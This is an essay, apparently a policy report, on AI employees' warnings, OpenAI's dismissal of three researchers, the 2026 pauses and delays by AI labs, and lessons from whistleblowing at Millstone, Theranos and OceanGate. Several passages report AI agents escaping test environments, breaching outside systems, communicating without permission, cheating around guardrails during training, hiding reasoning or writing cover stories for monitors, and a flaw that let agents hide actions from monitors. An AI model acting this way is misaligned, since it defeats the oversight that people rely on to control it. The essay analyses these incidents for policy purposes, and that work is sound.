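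On the day of the first report, Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand transparency. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI had ended its September training pause weeks earlier, so the second request probably concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, the model whose launch it had cancelled. The Democrats' appeal is the clearest attempt so far to use the dismissals as grounds for a delay. OpenAI was free to refuse, but Democrats have since won the House and from January 2027 will control committees that can issue subpoenas.

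California's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up, would not get the researchers their jobs back.

### Whether staff became more cautious

The researchers wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later told the Journal that colleagues were saying they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. These reports are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, but former colleagues are the people a frightened employee would most likely confide in. Some former OpenAI staff outside the case agreed that the firings would discourage dissent. They were predicting how others would react, which is weaker evidence than a current employee describing a conversation they had avoided.

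The circumstances give staff good reason to be cautious, whatever OpenAI intended. Investigators asked employees to open their personal phones, and the company then dismissed three people without publicly saying which rule each had broken. Employees who cannot tell what is prohibited will probably avoid some conduct that is allowed. Thezvi observed that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the case, which could reflect fear or ordinary discretion about colleagues' employment.

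Some evidence points the other way. KJZZ reports that, in a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. On 22 October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The dismissals therefore did not end formal cooperation with evaluators, as the three researchers had feared they would, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

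OpenAI employees also kept talking to reporters after the dismissals, and some were among the more than two dozen sources for Axios's November report on unreleased models. But Balesni and Korbak had criticised OpenAI or its technology under their own names while they worked there. If their colleagues now speak only anonymously, the public may hear just as many warnings while managers hear fewer from people they can question. A manager who gets a specific objection in time can delay a launch, but an anonymous quotation in a news report may be too general to act on.

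Outsiders cannot measure the change because OpenAI has not published an anonymous staff survey of the kind the Future of Life Institute recommends. Clear rules about what employees may share could reduce the fear, whoever was right about the firings. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access to its offices and internal systems, and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. A researcher in Balesni's position at Anthropic would at least know not to share information on that topic.

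## Public warnings, leaks and the delays of 2026

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed were among many AI employees who spoke out in 2026. That year OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together delayed, paused or dropped at least thirteen releases, training runs and tests. Judging by the dates and the companies' own accounts, models that broke out of their test environments caused more of these decisions than employees' warnings did. But employees may have influenced how the companies responded.

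### The July letter and the resignations

In February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. In July, more than a thousand staff at AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for slower development, whereas the Right to Warn letter of 2024 had mainly called for the freedom to speak about risks.

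A letter about a whole industry does not identify a particular model that a manager could fix, and SB 53 probably does not protect employees from retaliation for signing one. The signatories' best protection was their number, since no laboratory could easily replace hundreds of its staff at once.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Anthropic listed on the stock market about ten weeks later, so leaving when he did probably cost him a lot of money.

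David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October, in the week that news of the three dismissals broke. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (its rules for managing dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports on 12 launches. In an essay that the blogger thezvi quotes at length, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted laboratories to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

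Robinson also wrote that companies need new science before they create significantly more capable systems, to ensure those systems make safe choices when nobody is looking. A company that took this literally would have to stop building stronger models until that science existed. According to thezvi, Robinson is not especially worried about extinction and bases his case on more ordinary accidents, so executives may find it easier to accept. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised the Right to Warn letter in 2024, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct".

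Six or seven weeks later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced "safety cases" and that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the nuclear industry has long relied on them. The change is close to what Robinson asked for, but OpenAI did not credit him and may have planned it before he left.

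Neither Coxon nor Robinson could have relied on SB 53 for what he published, because the act protects reports to officials and certain colleagues and does not mention former employees. Robinson benefited more from OpenAI backing down over its exit contracts in 2024, because under the old terms he could have lost his vested equity for publishing an essay like his.

### Leaks to the press

A leak can stop a launch only if it comes out beforehand, and the best-known leaks of 2026 mostly revealed things that had already happened. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. OpenAI's November post names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. The leak made the reason for the delay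 public but did not cause the delay.

Leaks also did less to reveal incidents than disclosures by victims and the companies themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Insiders mainly helped to explain incidents afterwards. The New York Times, for example, revealed that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the attack.

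The Axios report of 24 November by Mills was different, because it concerned models that the companies had not yet released. Her sources said that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They blamed two developments:

- In reinforcement learning, a capable model may find that cheating, including getting round safety guardrails, raises its score, and the training then encourages more cheating.
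- The most advanced models now write down less of their reasoning, and some have hidden it entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and feared they would put profits first.

A large number of people gave this serious warning, but the companies' replies mostly repeated what they had already disclosed, OpenAI in its post six days earlier and Anthropic to investors in October. The report had more effect on politicians. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called delaying action until the next year "absolutely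 indefensible".

Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price in premarket trading on the day of the report. One morning's price is weak evidence that the report caused the fall, but being listed gives a company a new reason to worry about what its employees tell reporters.

### Every known delay and pause

The table covers the four companies up to the beginning of December 2026. It includes products held back for reasons other than safety, since leaving them out would make safety look like the only reason companies delay products. "None known" means that there is no public account of an insider playing a part in the decision.

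| Date in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Trigger on record | Insider's part | Does SB 53 protect that route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: release of Mythos | Until June | The company's own decision | None known | Not applicable |
| March | OpenAI: ChatGPT's adult mode | Indefinitely | Objections from staff and investors | Staff objected internally | Reports to managers count, but this danger probably does not |
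| Late July | OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied; a limited version soon resumed | Hugging Face attack | Two employees had warned executives without effect | Yes, for covered employees |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Varied; much of it still paused on 18 August | Signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | None known | Not applicable |
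| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Same ignored warnings | Yes, for covered employees |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Same ignored warnings | Yes, for covered employees |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Followed breaches of three organisations during tests | None known | Not applicable |
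| By mid-September | Meta: a Muse model | Not public | Safety and security concerns | None known | Not applicable |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | None known | Not applicable |
| Late September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date; still held back on 18 November | Internal tests | Staff tested the model as part of their jobs | Yes, for covered employees who report a qualifying danger |
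| By October | Google: Gemini 3.5 Pro | Dropped | No reason known | None known | Not applicable |
| November | Anthropic: start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Higher safety and security standards | None known | Not applicable |
| By 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Until its misuse filters improve | Risk of misuse | None known | Not applicable |

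Several entries come from single reports. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited the Muse delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. United Daily News reported that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, gives the dates for Mythos, citing a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

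Five of the thirteen stops followed incidents in which models broke out of their test environments or breached someone else's systems. Adult mode is the only case in which employees' objections are publicly reported as a reason, and investors objected to it too.

Insiders may have played a larger part in the delays than the table shows. California keeps covered employees' reports out of its public records, and companies rarely publish what staff tell them in private. Outsiders know about the two OpenAI employees' warnings only because reporters saw the emails. If a similar email had persuaded Anthropic to stop its evaluations, the table would probably still list "None known".

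The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it can be to tell a whistleblower from an employee doing their job. Somebody at OpenAI ran the tests and passed on the results, and the company cancelled the launch. SB 53 would probably protect a covered employee from retaliation for reporting that result as a specific danger to the public. But the tester only needs that protection if managers don't want to hear the result, and in this case they acted on it.

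### The Hugging Face attack as a trigger

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and immediately began pausing work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

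In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to attack its own research environments in search of weaknesses and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. According to OpenAI's September post "Path to Astra", the largest run restarted on 28 August.

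OpenAI attributed the August measures to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI told reporters the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. That claim deserves some suspicion, because a company would rather appear prudent than admit it was caught out. But the evidence about Astra gave OpenAI a separate reason to act, and the company probably would have paused some of the Astra work even if no agent had escaped.

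OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. A whistleblower law would have done little about this, because the team does not seem to have been afraid to speak. The problem was that the information did not reach the right people in a form they understood.

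The insiders who had warned about monitoring were right to worry, but OpenAI stopped work only after the attack. Its new monitoring will continue after the pauses end, and OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### The September pause and its end

On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced days later that it was pausing the training of its most capable models, along with most other work in which those models used tools. The 11-day pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, though OpenAI did not announce that it had ended until 23 October.

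During the pause, OpenAI used teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed them and now trains its frontier models without live internet access, in an environment it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

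No public account describes a whistleblower helping to start or end this pause. David Robinson cannot have caused it, because he resigned at about the time it ended. The news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra also came before he left.

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found more flaws during a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

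### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to the Associated Press report in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The company postponed the training itself, which should affect later models as well, although CyberScoop's summary calls this a delay to the model's release.

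Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, neither a safety incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision. Amodei wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, onto safety work, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one.

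Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides when the work is good enough to resume. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

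These are good reasons not to take the announcement as proof of great sacrifice, but Anthropic probably did delay something. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, and a false statement there could get the company sued. Tech Trenches accepts this argument too. The Axios report of 24 November could not have prompted the decision, because the prospectus shows that Anthropic had made it at least four weeks earlier. If insiders influenced the decision, they did so in private or through the events of September.

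### Did Coxon's resignation move Amodei?

On 12 September, within about a week of Coxon's resignation, his chief executive, Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Thezvi writes that Coxon provided "the tipping point for the current preference cascade". In a preference cascade, people who privately hold an unpopular view start to say so once they see others doing it. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that Coxon's departure pushed Amodei to publish.

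In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two other reasons for changing his mind and does not mention a resignation. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that a swarm with the same faults but greater abilities could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

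Executives do not always give their real reasons, so the timing of Amodei's essay might still suggest a link to Coxon's departure. If he had published on a random day in the roughly ten weeks between OpenAI's admission on 21 July and the end of September, there was about a one in ten chance that it would fall in the week after Coxon left. That is weak evidence for a link. It is weaker still because people could have credited many other events that summer if the essay had followed them, such as METR's report on the attack in late August.

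The order of events also counts against the theory. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, and Anthropic had halted some of its evaluations, before Coxon resigned. More than a thousand employees had already signed the July letter, so he did not start the trend of speaking out. Coxon and Amodei worked at the same company and had both read about the same attack. Their shared worries could explain why each acted in September.

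The essay commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, a commitment that a company would struggle to agree on in a few days. Coxon could plausibly have affected when Amodei published and how forcefully he wrote, but he is unlikely to be the reason Amodei wanted a slower pace. He might have had more influence on the pretraining delay, which Anthropic chose sometime before 26 October, but Amodei's stated reasons for the delay do not include him.

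The July letter is more likely than Coxon to have influenced the essay. Amodei calls his plan "pacing the frontier" and links the phrase to a website of the same name. He therefore took up the employees' slogan, though he asked for less than some of them wanted. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

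### Wiblin's case for staff pressure

The podcast host Wiblin calls the record of holding AI companies to account "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort involved. He credits journalists and outside experts as well as staff who object or resign, and he wants more of all three.

Amodei describes a mechanism that supports Wiblin's view. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. A researcher who resigns in protest likewise shows a company that its practices affect whom it can employ. The best researchers are also expensive to replace. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that competition for talent has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds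 of millions of dollars. It also cites an Axios report that researchers' influence has spread to company politics, with the example of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who abandoned plans to spend a further $25 million.

Wiblin also describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. The draft would have let only the commerce secretary seek an order to halt training, and the secretary would have had to prove to a single federal court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. It would also have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

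This is a limited success for public pressure. By Wiblin's account, Anthropic seemed willing only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, and would still deny them the power to halt training or deployment. Wiblin was still urging Anthropic's staff to speak up, which suggests outsiders had supplied much of the pressure so far.

Most of the clear successes were limited in that they did not require a company to give up a model. OpenAI changed its exit contracts, Brockman kept his money, and Anthropic agreed to redraft part of a bill.

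Suppose, using invented numbers, that Halden would lose $50 million for every senior researcher it had to replace, and that its next model would earn $10 billion a year. A six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion if customers bought from a rival instead of waiting. If ten researchers threatened to resign, Halden would stand to lose $500 million, so it could rationally let them go. The delay would be cheaper than the resignations only if at least 24 threatened to leave. The same ten could easily get a contract rewritten, because that would cost Halden almost nothing.

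The strongest demonstration of staff power so far was the revolt that restored Altman at OpenAI in November 2023, and it did not favour caution. Staff who own equity may also press a company to launch sooner. Successful warnings are easier to see than failed ones, because a company that ignores a warning has no reason to announce it.

Wiblin's critics still have to explain why the companies responded to incidents by stopping work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held back its largest run for weeks, although it could have repaired the flaw and continued the run while it improved the rest. More than a thousand people in the industry had asked for slower development that summer. Executives may have chosen the longer pause because they expected more resignations, or because they were frightened by what their models had done. Internal messages about how OpenAI decided the length of its pauses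 could help to distinguish these explanations, and California's lawsuit may make some of the messages public.

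## What insider reports have stopped in other industries

AI companies have so far stopped work after incidents more often than after warnings from their staff. Insiders in some older industries have achieved more. One engineer's complaint about a pool of spent fuel helped keep three nuclear reactors shut for years, and a junior laboratory worker's complaint helped close a blood-testing laboratory. But after an insider warned about a submarine, the dives continued until five people had died. Much of the difference came from what the regulators were already allowed to do.

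### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

To study what makes people come forward, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. They typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened. They left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges.

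| What they coded | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation | At least 90% |
| Moral motives, at least in part | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motives | 27% |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| The last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
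| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |

Fraud was the most common subject, at 23%, followed by safety violations at 20%, or only six cases. Many whistleblowers had more than one motive, so a company can often say truthfully that its accuser has a grudge, but that has little bearing on whether the accusation is correct. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and about as many feared retaliation.

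Beri and Baker found 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, which lasted a median of three years. The wrongdoing had usually begun before anyone reported it, so this figure does not measure how long reports took to stop it. They did not count how many reports halted an operation. At least two thirds of the organisations had faced whistleblowers before, and at least 53% would face them again, which suggests that even a famous report often leaves an organisation's habits unchanged.

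The sample cannot show how often insider reports succeed. Beri and Baker say it includes only people who "tipped successfully", and both lists favour famous cases. If 1,000 engineers had reported dangers and 970 of them had achieved nothing, the lists would omit most of those 970. Even with a random sample of 30, if 60% had suffered retaliation, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

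### Millstone

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran three reactors at the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut. Refuelling a reactor involves moving hot fuel rods into a pool of water. Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* reports that staff at Millstone's Unit 1 were supposed to move only a third of the rods into the pool, after 250 hours of cooling. Galatis found that they were moving all of them, sometimes only 65 hours after shutdown. The shortcut saved two weeks of downtime per refuelling, or about $7 million in replacement power at $500,000 a day.

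Galatis feared that if the main cooling system failed while all the fuel was in the pool, the water could boil. He raised the problem in 1992. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, his supervisors denied for 18 months that the problem existed, and the consultants they hired to prove him wrong eventually agreed with him. In May 1993 he wrote to the vice president in charge of nuclear engineering, who set up a task force but thought Galatis's calculations were too pessimistic.

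On 21 August 1995 Galatis and a small campaign group petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, to shut Unit 1. Events then moved quickly, according to Taylor (1997), in *Millstone Restart Review Process*, a paper by the agency's top staff official:

- **4 November 1995.** Northeast shut Unit 1 for a refuelling it had already planned.
- **13 December 1995.** The NRC told Northeast that before restarting the unit it must report what it had done to keep within its licence.
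- **February and March 1996.** Northeast shut Units 2 and 3 after it found faults in their safety equipment.
- **June 1996.** The NRC moved all three units to a category of plants that could restart only with the commissioners' permission.

The NRC acted 114 days after the petition, but Galatis had first raised the problem about three years earlier. The operator, Northeast, shut down all three reactors itself, including Unit 1 for routine refuelling. The agency's decisive power was to refuse a restart, which turned Unit 1's stop of perhaps a few weeks into a permanent closure. Unit 3 could not begin restarting until the end of June 1998, 27 months after it had shut. Unit 2 restarted in May 1999 after more than three years, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

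The NRC agreed with Galatis only in part. In its final answer to his petition, it found that Northeast had operated Unit 1 in violation of its licence (NRC, 1999). But the NRC's technical review had concluded that Units 1 and 3 could safely move all their fuel at once. Although the NRC did not accept his view of the danger, it kept the reactors shut because Northeast had not run the plant as its safety documents described, and because later scrutiny found many other faults.

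The agency also fined Northeast $2.1 million in December 1997, equal to about four days of replacement power at $500,000 a day. At that rate, a year's closure would have cost more than $180 million, so the closure was a far greater financial threat to the company than the fine.

Others had complained before Galatis. An NRC review covering ten years found that Millstone had generated an average of 42 allegations a year. Time reports that agency officials had known about the fuel practice for a decade, and the NRC defended it as common and safe where a plant's cooling system could handle the heat. Galatis's petition forced the agency to answer formally while its inspector general was investigating, and Time's 1996 report added publicity. Ordinary complaints had evidently not been enough, though it is hard to say whether the petition, the investigation or the publicity mattered most.

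In October 1996 the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) kept all three reactors shut until Northeast had a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. No AI regulator can do this. Northeast's own studies since 1991 had found that managers tended to punish such employees. The company had to hire an independent body to oversee the plan, give that body's staff free access to the site and let it report to the agency and the company at the same time. An official said in an NRC statement (1999) that the breakdown in how the station treated safety concerns was among the reasons for the orders that prolonged the shutdown.

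The effects spread to other companies. *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes how the NRC asked every reactor owner to state under oath that its plants were operating within their limits, then sent teams of engineers to check some of the plants. One team found a flaw at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan that could have caused a meltdown after a small pipe break. The plant's two reactors shut in September 1997, two years after the petition, and the owner fixed that flaw by drilling holes in some interior walls. Northeast also closed its Haddam Neck reactor for good. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, thought the agency had responded about right.

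Six reactors stopped at least partly because of a chain of events that Galatis began, and two of them, Millstone Unit 1 and Haddam Neck, never restarted. Lochbaum says Northeast closed those two because it did not want to pay for repairs. This is still the closest parallel to a change of pace across an industry. Customers kept getting electricity during the halt at Millstone, though, because Northeast bought it from other generators. Similarly, if an AI laboratory halts a model, its customers can switch to a rival's model if it is nearly as good.

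### Theranos

Theranos was a start-up that claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung, who had just left university, worked in its laboratory in Newark, California. She later testified that colleagues, managers, an executive and a board member had all rebuffed her concerns, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. She left in 2014 and complained in September 2015 to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. American laboratories need a certificate to test patients' samples lawfully.

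CMS inspectors finished their on-site inspection on 20 November 2015. On 25 January 2016, about four months after Cheung's complaint, the agency told Theranos that faults in its blood-cell testing put patients in "immediate jeopardy" and gave it ten days from receiving the letter to respond. Theranos asked for more time and replied on 12 February. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) explains why the agency rejected the reply. Theranos had cited exhibits it did not send and had concluded that no patients were likely to be affected without showing how it knew. It also said it "may" use a certain type of audit but did not describe how the audit would work.

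CMS only had to find that the laboratory fell short of written conditions, not that a wrong result had hurt anyone. Theranos then had to show that it had fixed the faults. In July 2016 the agency revoked the certificate, which also barred the laboratory's owners and operators from running any laboratory for at least two years. Cheung testified that her complaint led to the investigation behind the ban on Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder (BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

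The legal process took about ten months from complaint to revocation, and could have taken longer. KQED noted that Theranos had 60 days before the revocation took effect and two rounds of appeals that might delay it. But one customer, the pharmacy chain Walgreens, acted sooner. Healthcare Innovation's *Theranos Flagged by CMS for “Condition-Level Deficiencies” In Labs* reported that after the January letter, Walgreens said it would send no more patient samples to Newark until Theranos had fixed everything. By the time Theranos announced its appeal in August, it said it had already stopped testing patients' samples there, according to Fortune (2016).

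As at Millstone, the regulator did not act on everything the critics had alleged. Theranos, which had every reason to stress the point, said that CMS had made no findings on several accusations in the press, including that the company had cheated on proficiency tests, which check a laboratory's accuracy. Even so, an insider's complaint can be useful without being right in every detail if it leads inspectors to collect their own evidence.

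### The *Titan* submersible

One person in Beri and Baker's sample, David Lochridge, did not succeed in stopping the work. He was director of marine operations at OceanGate, an American company that planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 he gave the company a written report criticising its tests of the hull, and it dismissed him within days.

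Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that handles retaliation claims by workers in many industries. The agency passed his safety concerns to the Coast Guard. OceanGate sued him for disclosing confidential information, and they settled later that year. Nobody halted the project, and on 18 June 2023, almost five and a half years after his report, the *Titan* imploded and killed all five people aboard.

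OceanGate had replaced the hull that Lochridge inspected, so he had not predicted the new one's failure. But the new hull also lacked independent certification, which the company had chosen to do without, arguing that outside review slowed innovation. Coast Guard investigators later concluded that the deaths were preventable.

Like Galatis, Lochridge had expertise, written evidence and a specific complaint. He reached the government within weeks, while Galatis spent about three years raising his concerns inside the company. But OceanGate did not need a certificate to keep diving in international waters, so no official could stop the dives by withholding a permit. The agency that received Lochridge's complaint mainly dealt with how his employer had treated him. An AI employee who complains to a labour agency about retaliation would face much the same problem, since the agency could help with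 the employee's job but could not act on the model.

Lochridge's inclusion also casts some doubt on Beri and Baker's description of the sample as successful reports, because he became well known through an accident that his report had failed to prevent.

### Rewards and deterrence

A report that doesn't shut anything down can still change a company's behaviour if other managers start to expect that somebody will report them. The best evidence for this comes from financial fraud, where researchers have many cases to compare.

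The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, so informants can claim a share of what the government recovers. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so these rewards may not explain the whole gap. About four in five employees whose names became known lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed, so the rewards may have compensated them for a real loss.

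Jaron Wilde, an accounting researcher, studied companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with the government after raising financial concerns, and compared them with similar companies that had faced none. The companies named in complaints became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because companies that are behaving unusually badly when an employee complains may tend to improve afterwards. But the result suggests that a report can deter misconduct even when the employee is mainly complaining about a lost job.

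The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's whistleblower rewards, which are worth 10% to 30% of the money collected. Because the act applied to all listed companies at once, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee had no unaffected group to study. They instead compared companies that already faced similar state laws with companies that did not. Accounting fraud fell by between a tenth and a quarter at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. These estimates depend on how well researchers can infer undetected fraud, which nobody can observe directly.

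Beri and Baker cite a review of laboratory experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, while the evidence on whether money weakens moral motives is mixed. They favour rewards for AI whistleblowers, though only four people in their sample had used a process that could have paid them.

Rewards also attract many reports of little value. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people. Critics say its whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff; with 40, each would have had more than 600 tips. An AI office would probably get fewer tips, but it would need people who could tell a dangerous test result from a misunderstood one. If the office often punished companies over false reports, they would have less reason to behave well, since they might be punished either way.

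### Why fraud is a poor guide to lawful danger

Whistleblowing deters fraud by making punishment more likely. Suppose a company's executives could gain $20 million by hiding losses from investors and would pay $100 million if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected penalty is $10 million, and purely selfish executives would cheat. If a reward programme for whistleblowers raises the chance to 30%, the expected penalty rises to $30 million, which is more than the executives would gain by cheating.

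Suppose Halden can launch a model a month early by skipping a safety test that no law requires. It would face no legal penalty, however many employees reported the decision. Halden might still fear bad publicity or losing staff, but the studies of fraud did not measure those effects separately. Even if Halden had promised the test in its published framework, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be tiny compared with a month's revenue from the model, so skipping the test would still be more profitable even if Halden were certain to be caught.

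Rewards would be limited for the same reason. If California paid whistleblowers up to 30% of a penalty, as the SEC does, Maya could receive at most $300,000 for exposing one violation, less than her annual salary of $400,000. She would receive nothing for reporting a danger that broke no law, because there would be no penalty to share.

Fraud is also easier to recognise. Executives who hide losses know they are doing wrong, so exposure usually stops them, but managers who think a model is safe enough can defend their decision openly. OpenAI's executives heard the warnings about poor monitoring and put the schedule first. Managers in that position already have the information, so a whistleblower needs somebody who can overrule them.

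Whistleblowing may suit AI better than fraud in one respect, because violations may be harder to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programmes as a way for countries to check each other's compliance with limits on AI. It judges them relatively simple to put into practice but their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are. A few accountants can hide a fraud, but a large training run involves many people, and more than a thousand AI employees publicly asked for slower development in July 2026. A company would therefore probably struggle to break a binding limit in secret if one existed. The research on fraud is thus better evidence of how well insiders could enforce an AI rule than of what they can achieve without one.

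### What the successful cases had in common

Galatis and Cheung both complained internally without success, then succeeded by going to regulators that already licensed the work. Northeast could not run a reactor, and Theranos could not test patients' blood, without permission that an agency could withdraw. AI laboratories need no such permission to train a model, and officials who want to stop a laboratory from doing so must generally persuade a court.

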